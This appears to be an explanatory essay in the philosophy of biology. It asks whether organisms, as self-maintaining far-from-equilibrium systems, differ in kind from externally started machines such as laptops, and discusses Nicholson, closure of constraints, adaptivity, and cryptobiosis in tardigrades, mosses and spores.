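# Self-starting organisms and externally activated computers: is the difference one of kind?

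## What does it mean to say that life starts itself and a computer has to be started?

Organisms and machines are both bounded physical systems that turn energy into work and have parts that work together towards some end. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that an animal's body is a machine, far more intricate than a clock but different from it only in degree. Biologists have used the idea ever since, updating the machine as technology changed. They have likened the organism in turn to a clock, a steam engine, a chemical factory and a computer, as the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson recounts in *Organisms* (2013).

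Critics of this tradition think the difference is one of kind, meaning that no series of small changes could remove it. One of their arguments is that an animal moves and feeds without anyone setting it going, while a clock stands still until someone winds it and a computer does nothing until someone switches it on. How much this shows depends on what "starting itself" means, since the phrase covers several things that can occur separately.

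### The active organism and the reactive machine

The clearest modern statement is in Nicholson (2018), *Reconceptualizing the Organism*. Organisms, he writes, are "primary sources of activity", whereas machines need external activation: something outside them has to set them in operation. Someone winds the clock, turns on the computer, starts the car, presses the keys of the organ. His foil is the vending machine, which sits idle until a coin drops in and then delivers an article by a fixed internal mechanism. A biologist who pictures organisms this way treats a stimulus as the coin. Nicholson objects that an organism is never idle. Processes are already under way in it when the stimulus arrives, and all the stimulus can do is modify them. It follows, he thinks, that an organism's internal state, and so its history, often shapes its response more than the stimulus does. A machine goes back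 to its resting state after each use, and apart from wear its past leaves no trace. (That last remark suits a vending machine better than a computer with a hard disk.)

His claim gets stronger partway through the argument. He first says that organisms are "inherently" active and machines "typically" reactive, which leaves room for exceptions among machines. One sentence later, he says that machines must be activated from outside. His only support for the stronger claim is the list of examples.

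Nicholson credits the contrast to Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who later founded general system theory, and to his 1952 book *Problems of Life*. *The basis of theory building in biology lies in the organism concept* (Drack and Betz, 2017) quotes the passage, in which von Bertalanffy includes the view of the organism as "primary activity" rather than "primary reactivity" among the principles of a biology of whole organisms. In *General System Theory* (1968), he reprints lines from 1937 that call the organism "an intrinsically active system" even when no stimulus reaches it. On this view, the nervous system produces rhythmic movements unprompted, and reflexes were added later, in both evolution and development.

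Von Bertalanffy was arguing mainly with psychologists. Behaviourists explained conduct as response to stimuli, and he grouped them with psychoanalysts, cyberneticians and everyone who thought of the brain as a computer, because he thought they all modelled man on a robot. Against them he cited play, exploration and creative work. He used the machine mainly as a contrast and wrote little about what machines might one day do. Drack and Betz note that in 1937 he could only speculate about what causes an organism's spontaneous activity, although he tied it closely to the organism's exchange of matter and energy with its surroundings. He also wrote that organisms can partly "congeal into machines" as their parts specialise and lose flexibility, though never completely. A difference of kind may therefore survive, but organisms can be more or less machine-like.

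### Four questions

The term "self-starting" conflates at least four questions. How did the thing first start running? What supplies its energy? What triggers a particular act? Does it cease to exist when its activity stops?

The trigger of an act is different from the energy behind it, though people easily confuse the two. A trigger is the event that begins an activity, and it may be tiny. The finger on a light switch, for example, does not supply the current. Von Bertalanffy uses the term "trigger causality" for cases where a small change in one leading part is amplified into a large change in the whole system. So a thing can draw all its power from outside and still contain the trigger of what it does, or it can contain its own power and be triggered from outside.

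| | Laptop | Candle flame | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did it first come to run? | People built it and someone pressed the power button | Someone held a match to the wick | A parent cell divided, with its chemistry already running |
| What supplies its energy? | The mains, directly or through a battery | Wax and oxygen | Food or light from its surroundings |
| What triggers a particular act? | A keystroke, a network message, a timer inside it | A draught makes it flicker, if that counts as an act | A change outside it or in its own internal state |
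| Does it cease to exist when its activity stops? | No | Yes | Yes, according to Nicholson, though dormant cells make this contentious |

The bacterium inherited a process that was already running, so it did not start itself when it first came into being. The same is true of every organism whose beginning anyone has observed, since organisms come from earlier organisms. If "self-starting" meant getting going from a state of rest, it would describe none of them. Nobody had to switch the bacterium on, but that is also true of a forest fire spreading from tree to tree.

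Energy does not distinguish the three either, because all of them take it from outside. Nicholson stresses that organisms depend totally on their environment for energy. In *Organisms or Machines?* (Jain 2016), the interviewer pointed out to him that organisms need food, suitable surroundings and, in the human case, doctors. Nicholson replied that an autonomous system acts on its own behalf, and that it can do so without being self-sufficient. So self-starting cannot mean self-sufficient. If anything, the laptop needs less from outside than an organism does, since it can lie in a drawer for a year with no supply of anything and still be a laptop. Organisms outlast flames and whirlpools when supplies fail because they carry reserves, but this does not set them apart from the laptop, which has a battery.

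Nicholson's remark that a stimulus only alters activity already in progress bears on the question about triggers, though it proves less than it seems to. It distinguishes a bacterium from a vending machine or a laptop that is off, but not obviously from a laptop that is on. That laptop's processor is already running, and a keystroke modifies what it does next.

A laptop does differ from an organism in what happens when its activity stops. Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who has popularised the contrast, quotes an illustration from John Dupré and Nicholson in which a typewriter left in an empty loft will still work ten years later, while a hamster will not last long. Nicholson's case rests mainly on this difference. For an organism, he says, "activity is a necessary condition for existence". The earlier paper has a table of eleven differences between organisms and machines, none of which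 concerns who or what starts the system. The nearest entry is that operation and existence depend on each other in organisms but are independent in machines, and the need for a switch is at most a symptom of that independence.

Needing to be started from outside is not a reliable sign that a thing's existence is independent of what it does. A match lights a flame from outside, just as a finger starts a laptop, but the flame lasts only as long as it burns. Anyone who argues from "a person had to turn it on" to "its existence does not depend on what it does" therefore needs a further premise.

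### Running down, and running for whose sake

Thermodynamics explains why stopping destroys a flame but doesn't harm a laptop. When nothing flows through a system, it runs down to equilibrium, a state in which it undergoes no further overall change. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, and by the second law of thermodynamics, the universe's total supply of it keeps shrinking. A steady state can look like equilibrium because its form stays roughly constant, but a continuous flow maintains it. A candle flame settles into a steady state almost at once. Its heat vaporises wax and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off the products of burning. Without wax or air, the flame goes out. Physicists describe such a system, which would run down if energy or matter stopped flowing through it, as far from equilibrium.

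An organism stays far from thermodynamic equilibrium through metabolism, the chemical reactions by which it takes in energy and matter and rebuilds itself from them. A laptop's case and circuits sit at or near equilibrium and need no free energy to persist. Nicholson argues from this difference that organisms, unlike machines, must keep working to exist.

So far the flame and the bacterium fall on the same side of the distinction. Purpose is supposed to separate them from the laptop in a more interesting way. A purpose is intrinsic if it serves the system itself and extrinsic if it serves a maker or user. Nicholson borrows two examples from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, whereas the pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant for the good of its owner. The elephant doesn't have to know what its heart is for, and a system can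 have both kinds of purpose. When engineers modify bacteria to make biofuel, the bacteria serve the engineers, but as Nicholson pointed out to Jain, they also go on making everything they need for themselves.

When defenders of the contrast call organisms self-starting, they mean that organisms have an intrinsic impulse to operate, which is a tendency to act that arises from the system's own organisation and serves its continued existence. This is a much stronger property than lacking an on-switch. A computer could turn itself on at six every morning and still have no such impulse, if nothing it then did helped it continue to exist. A flame is an awkward case because its burning does help to keep it burning, yet few people would say that a flame strives.

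### How strong is "categorical"?

Even if organisms have an intrinsic impulse and clocks and laptops do not, the difference could be categorical in a weaker or a stronger sense.

The claim might be true only of present machines. The evidence for this version is a list of examples like Nicholson's, which includes clocks, cars and computers, and a single new type of machine could overturn it. Nicholson accepts this. He told Jain that anyone who draws a line between organisms and machines has to allow that future technology might produce machines with the features that now seem distinctive of life. If engineers built a system that organised, produced, maintained and regenerated itself, he would be content to call it alive.

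A bolder version is that the laws of nature rule out such a system. Thermodynamics alone doesn't establish this. It explains why organisms must stay active to survive, but it doesn't forbid people to make things that are far from equilibrium, such as a flame. To defend the bolder version, one would have to identify something about the organisation of living things, beyond their being far from equilibrium, and show that no process of construction could produce it. Repeated failures by engineers would not be enough to show this.

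The remaining version bases the gap on what an artifact is. On the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry, an artifact is something made intentionally for a purpose. The definition goes back to Aristotle, who held that natural things have their origin in themselves, while crafted things have theirs in the form in the craftsman's mind. This can seem to imply that an artifact's purposes are always its maker's and never its own. If that inference is sound, no advance in engineering could close the gap, because whatever engineers built would still be an artifact.

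This sort of necessity is easy to establish, however, if it comes from how we define a word. If "machine" means a system whose purposes are all extrinsic, then no machine has an intrinsic impulse. But that definition wouldn't stop an engineer from building something with an intrinsic impulse. It would only mean that the result wasn't a machine. Nicholson comes close to this issue when he complains about people who stretch the word "machine" to cover whatever organisms do. One of his examples is a 1954 paper that compares the living body to a motor car whose chassis, brakes and pistons all contain fuel, some of which burns whenever the driver accelerates. Another is the self-winding clock to which the eighteenth-century physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie compared the human body. Nicholson asks in what sense the imaginary car is still like a car, and whether it can teach anyone anything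 about animals. This is a fair complaint about a metaphor, but it doesn't settle whether someone could make a clock that winds itself.

The word "artifact" also has vague boundaries. People who keep walking the same line between kitchen and vegetable garden will wear a path without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what is gained by denying that this path is an artifact when an identical one, trodden on purpose, counts as one. Domesticated plants and animals are also hard to classify by purpose, because what they do for human ends also serves their own biological ones. Vague boundaries don't abolish a distinction, but they are weak support for the claim that no series of small steps could cross it.

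Nicholson does not rest his case on the fact that organisms arise naturally and people make machines. In the earlier paper he treats that difference as less important than the others, since a living system built from scratch would still act on its own behalf. His position combines two claims. The first is that serving oneself and serving a user are different kinds of purposiveness, which he presents as a point about how systems are organised. The second is that every machine so far serves a user, which is an observation about the machines people have built.

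## How does an organism keep itself going, and is that a kind of striving?

When Nicholson writes that an organism acts on its own behalf, he partly means that its activity holds off a decay that would otherwise begin at once. A short equation describes this physical process, and it applies to many things besides organisms.

### The entropy balance

Entropy measures how far energy and matter have dispersed. The more entropy a system has at a given energy, the less work anyone can get out of it. A system's entropy, S, can change in two ways. Heat and matter carry entropy across its boundary, and friction, chemical reactions and the flow of heat from hot to cold produce more of it inside. As rates of change over time:

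dS/dt = dₑS/dt + dᵢS/dt

Here dₑS/dt is the rate of entropy exchange with the surroundings and dᵢS/dt is the rate of internal entropy production. By the second law of thermodynamics, internal production is never negative, and it is positive in any system where something is happening. Exchange, however, can be positive or negative.

In a steady state the system's total entropy stays constant, so dS/dt is zero and dₑS/dt = −dᵢS/dt. The system must export entropy as fast as it produces it. This explains how living things can obey the second law, which nineteenth-century physicists had left unsettled. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, excluded living things from his 1851 statement of the law, and Hermann von Helmholtz thought it undecided whether living tissue obeyed it. As Nicholson recounts, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained in *What Is Life?* (1944) how it could. An organism takes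 in matter rich in free energy, degrades it, and sheds the resulting entropy into its surroundings, so its own entropy stays low while the combined entropy of organism and surroundings rises.

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat at a body temperature of about 310 kelvin, so the heat carries away entropy at a rate of 100/310, or about 0.32, watts per kelvin. Over a day that comes to 28 kilojoules per kelvin, roughly what 23 kilograms of ice would gain by melting. Food, oxygen, carbon dioxide and water also carry entropy in and out, but when the fuel is glucose they change the total by only about 3 per cent. If the heat could not escape, a 70-kilogram body would warm by about 1.5 degrees an hour and be in serious danger by the third hour.

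A computer processor drawing 100 watts turns nearly all of that power into heat. At 310 kelvin it would export entropy at the same rate as the person, 0.32 watts per kelvin, and at a more realistic 350 kelvin it exports 0.29. In their entropy balance, the person and the processor are doing the same thing.

Organisms and computers differ in what they use energy for. A body uses much of its energy to remake proteins and pump ions back across leaky membranes, and its cells would break down if it stopped. A processor uses its energy to switch transistors, and none of that rebuilds a transistor. The memory chips next to it are a partial exception. The electric charge that stores each bit drains away, and the circuitry has to rewrite it many times a second, so the memory's contents depend on a continuous flow of energy, although the memory cells themselves do not.

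### Static and dynamic stability

Nicholson bases his main argument against the machine view of life on a difference in stability. He says a machine has static stability, which it reaches when it stops, while an organism has dynamic stability, which it maintains by balancing what comes in against what goes out.

Organisms share dynamic stability with what the chemist Ilya Prigogine called dissipative structures, patterns that persist because energy or matter flows through them. Whirlpools and flames are examples. So are Bénard cells, the regular pattern of rolling currents that appears in a thin layer of liquid heated strongly enough from below. If the heating stops, the pattern disappears but the liquid remains.

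Nicholson considers several ways a machine might seem to have dynamic stability too. An engine burns fuel, for instance, so perhaps it metabolises. He replies that one can always distinguish a running engine's fixed frame from the materials that pass through it. The cylinder guides the burning petrol but takes no part in the reaction, whereas an organism's food becomes its body. The organism continues entirely through this exchange of matter. Nicholson quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who denied that the exchange is "a peripheral activity engaged by a persistent core".

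This is too strong if taken literally. People keep the same tooth enamel and much of the same protein in the lens of the eye throughout adult life. During a single heartbeat, the heart is as fixed a frame as any cylinder. But most of the body's frame does wear out, and the body itself replaces it.

Bicycles and typewriters raise another difficulty, because they change shape to work. According to Nicholson, their parts only move through a fixed cycle and return to where they began, and the only lasting change is wear. A salamander, by contrast, can regrow a lost leg. Nicholson grants that engineers can build some self-repair into machines, but he thinks a fixed architecture would still limit them.

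Nicholson's answer about thermostats is weaker. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s for the steady states that an open, living body maintains, and after the Second World War the cyberneticists extended the word to any device that corrects itself by feedback. Nicholson objects that thermostats and homing missiles cannot truly maintain themselves because they are closed systems near equilibrium, but a missile burning propellant is neither closed nor near equilibrium.

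Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, have a better answer. Cyberneticists define the goal of a feedback device as the range within which it keeps some variable. This definition doesn't distinguish a range chosen by a designer from one the system must stay within to exist. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees would still exist if it failed and the room got cold.

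Nicholson also imagines a machine whose owners replace every part over the centuries, like the ship of Theseus. Its form survives a complete change of matter, much as an organism's does. He finds three differences. People outside the machine replace its parts, they do so only when something breaks, and the design stays the same, whereas organisms grow and develop. The last two seem to be matters of degree, since a maintenance crew could replace parts continuously and modify the design as it went. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on who or what replaces the parts.

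### Structures that make one another

The most careful account of how a system can do its own replacing comes from Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They start by separating processes from constraints. A process is a change in which something turns into something else, such as a chemical reaction that converts A into B. A constraint affects the process without the process affecting it. More exactly, C is a constraint on the change from A to B over a certain timescale if it meets two conditions:

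- the change goes differently under the influence of C than it would without it;
- the features of C that make this difference are the same at the end of the change as they were at the beginning.

Enzymes meet both conditions. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and, although it briefly binds to the reacting molecules, is unchanged afterwards. Blood vessels also meet them. They carry oxygen close to every cell, so it doesn't have to diffuse the whole way, and their layout stays the same over one circuit of the blood.

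Constraints channel energy and matter that are already flowing, without contributing any. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which seems to give energy to the blood. They say the energy comes from chemicals in the muscle cells, which the beat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns that energy into movement and is still there afterwards.

Over longer periods, constraints such as enzymes and vessels do decay, so something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed when every member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. It must also be impossible to divide the set into two sets that are each closed.

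Protein production in a cell is a small example. Ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, assemble an enzyme by following the sequence of a strand of messenger RNA. The work uses up neither the ribosome nor the strand, so both count as constraints, and the enzyme depends on them. One such enzyme is RNA polymerase, which copies genes into RNA. It makes the messenger RNA that ribosomes follow, and also the RNA that forms the bulk of a bacterial ribosome. The ribosome, the messenger RNA and the polymerase can each be used many times, but when one breaks down, the cell can replace it only through the work of the others. A real cell has thousands of such constraints, including its membrane and the pumps in it.

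Even though the set is closed, the cell still needs food from outside. It may also need outside constraints that the set didn't make, such as the wall of a test tube, to help keep the set going.

An engine has constraints without closure. Its cylinder and piston make hot gas do work with energy that would otherwise be lost as heat, but that work doesn't produce cylinders. The biologist Stuart Kauffman pointed out that cells, by contrast, use some of their work to make the constraints that let them do work. A processor is like the engine in this respect, since its transistors channel current with great precision but are made in a factory.

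The definition also excludes some natural loops, such as the water cycle. Rain feeds rivers, rivers run to the sea, and seawater evaporates into clouds, so each stage helps to bring about the next and eventually itself. But these stages are transformations of the same water, directed by the sun and the slope of the land, which the cycle did not make. Rivers do carve their beds, but Mossio and Bich reply that the cycle would exist even if rivers didn't do this.

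Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism. Montévil and Mossio call such a list a theoretical horizon, and propose treating the largest known set of mutually dependent constraints as the system in the meantime. The boundary of that system may not be where we expect. Mossio and Bich see no objection in principle to counting an ecosystem as closed, and it would then have purposes of its own, as an animal does.

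### From self-maintenance to striving

Several philosophers think the way organisms persist also explains why they have purposes, and why things can go well or badly for them. The argument below combines their views, though none of them states all of it in this form.

1. An organism exists only as long as its activity keeps it far from equilibrium.
2. That activity maintains the structures that make the activity possible.
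3. So an organism's activity is directed at a goal, its own continued existence.
4. This goal sets a standard. Activity that keeps the organism in existence goes well and activity that undermines it goes badly, whatever a designer or an observer might prefer.
5. Organisms respond to how they are faring and change what they do when they are at risk.
6. Anything that regulates its activity by a standard arising from its own existence is striving, at least in a minimal sense.

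Jonas drew the most from the first step. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he observed that an organism's form is free of any particular matter, since it outlives the atoms that make it up at a given moment. But the organism must keep finding new matter or lose its form, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". Unlike a stone, a living thing has to keep achieving its existence, and he concluded that it is concerned with its own existence.

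Mossio and Bich argue that an organism's goal is its own continued existence, because the effects of its activity are among the conditions that allow it to exist. A knife's goal, by contrast, is to cut, which is different from the knife's existing. In an organism, causes still come before their effects. For example, the heart's beating at noon keeps alive the muscle that will beat at one o'clock.

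The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, however, who introduced the word autopoiesis for a system that continuously produces its own components and boundary, denied that such systems have goals. Mossio and Bich think this was a mistake that came from an idea of closure too vague to distinguish an organism from any other loop.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo contributed the step about responding to risk. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he argued that self-production alone gives an organism only an all-or-nothing standard, under which it is either still producing itself or dead. By that standard, hunger is no worse than being well fed, as long as the animal survives both. For there to be better and worse, an organism also needs what he called adaptivity. It must distinguish, in its behaviour, between changes that take it towards the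 limit of what it can survive and changes that take it away, and it must act to turn the first into the second.

Many who argue along these lines call the underlying condition precariousness, meaning that a system's parts and processes would cease without the activity of the whole. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic precariousness. Their model is the glider, a pattern of five "on" squares in the Game of Life, a grid in which a fixed rule determines each square's next state from its eight neighbours. Left alone, a glider moves diagonally across the grid. They argue that the kinds of precariousness a system has depend on which of its features are built in from the start and which emerge and would disintegrate without upkeep.

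In the ordinary Game of Life, the grid and the rule are built in, and only the glider emerges. A collision can destroy the glider, but the squares never wear out. Much the same is true of a program running on a laptop, which is an easily lost pattern on more durable hardware.

### Stones, flames and gliders

In the *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza held that each thing, so far as it can by its own power, strives to persevere in its being. He called this striving *conatus* and applied it to everything, including stones. His view also had room for metabolism, since he thought a composite body remains the same body when new parts of the same nature replace old ones. If Spinoza was right, both organisms and laptops strive, so striving can't mark a difference of kind between them.

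Defenders of the contrast can answer that an organism, unlike a stone, does work to stay in existence, which is the point of the thermodynamic premise. They also have reason to reject Spinoza's principle that only an external cause can destroy a thing, because an animal dies when it is cut off from its surroundings, while a stone lasts. *Conatus* in Spinoza's sense is therefore too broad to support the contrast, and it fits the stone better than the animal.

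The candle flame is a harder case, because it does work to persist. The philosopher Mark Bickhard calls this self-maintenance. The flame is a particular problem for Nicholson's version of the argument. He infers that things can be objectively good or bad for organisms from the fact that organisms must stay active to exist, but he says in the same passage that whirlpools must too. His inference as stated would also allow a draught to be bad for a flame.

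Defenders have two main replies. The first, from Mossio and Bich, appeals to closure. A dissipative structure makes at most one constraint, the overall pattern itself, and outside conditions settle nearly everything else about it. It has no division of labour and so no parts with functions. Some physicists and philosophers doubt that the pattern constrains anything, and regard it as merely a result of those conditions. Mossio and Bich leave the matter open, but say that if dissipative structures do constrain themselves, we have to accept that flames have intrinsic purpose too, of a very simple kind. This is consistent, but having purpose would then no longer separate the living from the non-living.

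The other reply appeals to adaptivity. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) explains Bickhard's distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. A flame can't change how it burns to find better conditions, but a bacterium can switch between activities as its situation changes. For example, when it senses a chemical gradient, it can tumble and swim in a new direction. This ability seems the right place to locate the difference.

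On this view, striving requires both dependence on one's own activity and regulation, which can occur separately. A flame depends on its own activity but doesn't regulate it. A thermostat regulates, as do robots that keep some internal variable within limits, but their existence doesn't depend on what they regulate. A bacterium depends on its own activity and also regulates it.

The bacterium's regulation tracks its survival only indirectly. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *Escherichia coli* swims towards some substances that it can't use as food. It responds to chemicals that usually accompany a good supply of energy, even when that supply is absent. Bacteria don't directly monitor how close they are to death, though Di Paolo's definition could suggest an organism that does.

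The glider is again a clean test because the limits of its survival can be calculated exactly. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul mapped the glider as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies between them. They then considered every arrangement of a patch of 78 squares, which covers a glider, its immediate surroundings and a further ring outside those. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements have a glider in the middle. The glider survives the next step in only about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of them, or roughly one in 800.

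These limits come from the glider's own organisation, unlike a programmer's rule that a simulated animal dies when its energy score reaches zero. To that extent the calculation supports the claim that a system can have its own conditions of success. But the glider does nothing to stay within its limits, so it has something to lose without striving to keep it. It cannot even sense the outer ring of squares, which helps to determine whether it survives. Beer and colleagues point out that a system can behave adaptively by sensing a good enough proxy for a limit instead of the limit itself, as Adler's bacteria also suggest.

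Their calculation also gives some reason to doubt that the standard is independent of any observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even if it re-forms immediately. They acknowledge that someone who counted the re-formed glider as a survivor would draw the limit elsewhere. A similar choice arises for an organism whose activity stops and later resumes.

Autopoiesis, at least as formally defined, can't replace adaptivity either. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reviews earlier research in which Beer found that gliders satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis. The block, a square of four "on" cells that never changes, also satisfies them.

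### Acting against one's own survival

Stones and flames suggest that a thing can persist, and even work to persist, without striving. Some organisms pose the opposite problem, because they seem to strive for something other than their own persistence. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they leave the sea. They swim upriver on their reserves, breaking down their own tissues, then spawn and die, usually within weeks. This looks as much like striving as anything in nature does, and it shortens the fish's life.

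Cells also kill themselves in an orderly way, a process called apoptosis. During the development of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, 131 of the 1,090 body cells that form die on schedule. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that the machinery of cell death cannot have a function under the account Mossio has developed with colleagues. On that account, a trait's function is its contribution to maintaining the system that maintains the trait, but this machinery destroys the cell that built it.

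For animals, the relevant system is plausibly the whole organism rather than the cell. The worm's organisation produces the cell-death machinery, and the deaths help to form a working worm. This doesn't explain every case, because some bacteria infected by a virus shut down and die before the virus can multiply. Their deaths protect the bacteria around them, but there is no larger organism to benefit.

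To handle such cases, Holt recommends changing the account, following a proposal by the philosopher Craig Delancey. A trait could then have a function either by helping to maintain its own system or by helping to produce or preserve others of the same type. This change accommodates the bacteria and the salmon, but it gives up the claim that everything in an organism is there for that organism's sake, which was the original contrast with machines. Holt thinks a contrast remains, because serving kin or a symbiotic partner is still very different from serving a user.

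Nicholson's process view allows another reply. He suggests that if an organism is really a stream of metabolism, the same stream can continue from one generation to the next. The salmon's death would then be one event in a longer process that does maintain itself. But this makes the lineage the thing that persists, and Mossio and Bich criticise evolutionary theories of purpose for exactly this, because they think such theories miss an individual organism's capacity to maintain itself. Defenders of the self-maintenance account can hardly rely on the lineage to explain salmon while objecting to evolutionary theorists who rely on it in other cases.

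A more modest view, that an organism must maintain itself in order to do anything else, seems easier to defend. A salmon, for example, can't reach the spawning ground unless it stays alive on the way. But self-maintenance need not be the goal of everything an organism does. Defenders of an intrinsic impulse would then have to weaken their claim and say that the impulse normally sustains the organism, with exceptions that evolution explains.

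Even this leaves open whether persisting is good for the organism. Thermodynamics can show that a cell must keep pumping ions if it is to survive. To conclude that the cell ought to pump them, or that things go badly for it when it doesn't, we must also assume that its survival is worth something. Holt argues that Peter McLaughlin, whose account of functions is close to Nicholson's, makes a value judgement of this kind by treating persistence as the only good, and so has not shown that the value exists in nature. Persistence would in any case be an odd point to being alive. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) notes that if life aimed at stability, its unattainable ideal would be the immortality of non-living matter.

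Some defenders accept that no further derivation is available. Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, holds that an individual that actively adapts when it could have passively disintegrated already expresses a value inherent in its way of life. He adds that this answer will not satisfy anyone looking for a functionalist or logical solution. Critics can reasonably reply that he has restated the premise in dispute. Without that premise, the biology supports a thinner notion, close to the minimal, non-intentional agency that Nicholson ascribes to organisms. A bacterium's activity comes from its own organisation, usually keeps it in existence and changes with its circumstances. Jonas's claim that its existence is also a concern to it goes much further, and neither the entropy balance nor closure of constraints establishes that claim.

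## Can a living thing be stopped and started again?

If an organism exists only while it works to hold off decay, then stopping the work should destroy it, and Nicholson accepts this. He says a machine can be switched on and off without damage, but organisms, like waterfalls and tornadoes, have no "off" switch. Sleep and hibernation slow metabolism without stopping it, and he thinks even seeds and spores keep a basal level going. In his view, an organism in complete stasis is dead, because it has reached thermodynamic equilibrium and can't come back. He cites the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1940 that nobody can halt a flame or an animal, inspect its parts and set it going again.

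An organism that stopped completely and later revived would be a counterexample. Biologists have known of candidates for three centuries and call the state cryptobiosis. *Deciphering the Biological Enigma* (Yoshida and Tanaka, 2022) quotes David Keilin's 1959 definition, which covers both an organism whose metabolism is "hardly measurable" and one whose metabolism has come "reversibly to a standstill". Nicholson can accept the first but not the second. Hibernation doesn't count as cryptobiosis, since a hibernating animal's metabolism is low but still measurable.

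### How long, and how many survive

In 1702 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described drying rotifers, tiny animals he had collected from a roof, and seeing them revive in water. John Needham watched worms come to life in wetted grains of blighted wheat, but he publicly withdrew his findings, partly because Lazzaro Spallanzani denied that such revivals happened. Spallanzani then changed his mind, and in 1766 he revived rotifers that had been dry for four years (Grzyb and Skłodowska, 2022, *Introduction to Bacterial Anhydrobiosis*).

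The best-studied examples among animals are tardigrades, which have eight legs and are mostly less than a millimetre long. A drying tardigrade contracts into a barrel-shaped body called a tun. Roszkowska, Gołdyn and colleagues (2023), in *How long can tardigrades survive in the anhydrobiotic state?*, dried four species on filter paper and wetted them again, in groups of 70, after intervals of up to 240 days. Of the animals wetted straight away, 94 to 100 per cent revived. After 240 days, about 40 per cent revived in two of the species and between 1 and 6 per cent in the other two. The survivors in those last two species twitched, but none was crawling a day later.

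These figures probably understate how long dried tardigrades can survive. *Echiniscus testudo*, one of the two species that did badly, has revived after about 20 years in dry moss, though reports of such long survival rest on a few animals found in stored samples. An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Tolerance to anhydrobiotic conditions among two coexisting tardigrade species* (2021), found no significant fall in survival after 240 days in two other species.

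Sørensen-Hygum, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling extreme desiccation tolerance in a marine tardigrade*, found that 98 per cent of their tardigrades survived a day of drying on paper and 10 per cent survived a year. They estimated that half would die within about 13 weeks of drying. They also kept some animals wet but unfed, and only 16 per cent were active after six weeks. Some of the wet animals may have died of old age. Even so, a tardigrade without food seems to have had a better chance of surviving if drying stopped it than if it stayed wet and active.

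Cold can preserve organisms for much longer. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* (Cannone, Corinti and colleagues, 2017) describes moss collected at the edge of a retreating Antarctic glacier. Radiocarbon dating put three samples at between 510 and 640 years old. After thawing the moss, Cannone and colleagues measured the light given off by its chlorophyll, which indicates how well photosynthesis is working. They counted anything above 0.2 as active. A moss that had emerged from the ice that same week scored 0.39 and went on to grow in the laboratory. A nearby moss that the glacier had never covered scored 0.53. Two of three samples that looked nearly dead also put out new leaves.

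The longest claimed pause is that of nematode worms from Siberian permafrost, which Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues (2023) assigned to a new species in *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms*. *Description of Panagrolaimus namibiensis n. sp.*, a paper on a desert relative that survives 24 hours in completely dry air, reports that the worms came from mammal burrows about 46,000 years old. That age applies to the worms only if none of them got into the burrows later.

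Human embryos have been stored for much less time, but the dates are not in dispute. *MIT Technology Review* reported that a boy born in Ohio in July 2025 came from an embryo that a clinic had frozen in 1994. Clinics now mostly vitrify embryos, which means cooling them with antifreeze chemicals so that their water turns to glass instead of ice. Whole organs are harder to cool and rewarm evenly. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that rat kidneys vitrified for up to 100 days could keep rats alive after being transplanted. In 2025 Alexander German and colleagues in Erlangen vitrified slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They reported that the rewarmed slices transmitted signals and could still strengthen the connections between their neurons, as happens in learning.

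### Is metabolism absent or only undetectable?

None of these survival figures shows that metabolism had stopped. Cannone and colleagues, for instance, tested their moss after it thawed and inferred what had happened under the ice from how long it had been buried. A defender of Nicholson can always say that some metabolism continued at a level too low for instruments to detect.

In at least one case, metabolism that seemed to have stopped had only slowed. Embryos of the brine shrimp *Artemia* can survive for long periods without oxygen, and Keilin's classification included a form of cryptobiosis for such cases. These embryos were the best candidates for it, but the physiologist James Clegg later found that they still had a low level of metabolism. They were wet, however, and the strongest argument that metabolism can stop applies to dry organisms.

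Enzymes work only when water molecules cover most of their surface. An organism is usually defined as fully dried when it contains less than 0.1 grams of water per gram of dry matter, which Grzyb and Skłodowska explain is too little to cover its proteins and membranes with a layer even one molecule thick. Some animals get that dry. *Mechanisms of Desiccation Tolerance*, a review, reports that two species of nematode lose nearly all the water in their cells. Bengt Carlsson, who has modelled the phases of cryptobiosis, holds that metabolism stops well before an animal finishes drying. Grzyb and Skłodowska define the dried state as one without metabolism, but they acknowledge that some researchers propose that dried cells maintain a basal steady state instead. Biologists still know little about which reactions can happen in a dried cell.

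Nicholson himself uses spores as an example, but the evidence on bacterial spores is unfavourable to his view. A spore of *Bacillus* contains a store of phosphoglyceric acid, which it uses as fuel in the first minutes of germination. In 2015 Peter Setlow's laboratory reported that spores kept in water at 37 degrees for up to 30 days used no significant amount of it. The experiment could have missed a very slow reaction, but it does not support the idea that spores must keep metabolising to survive.

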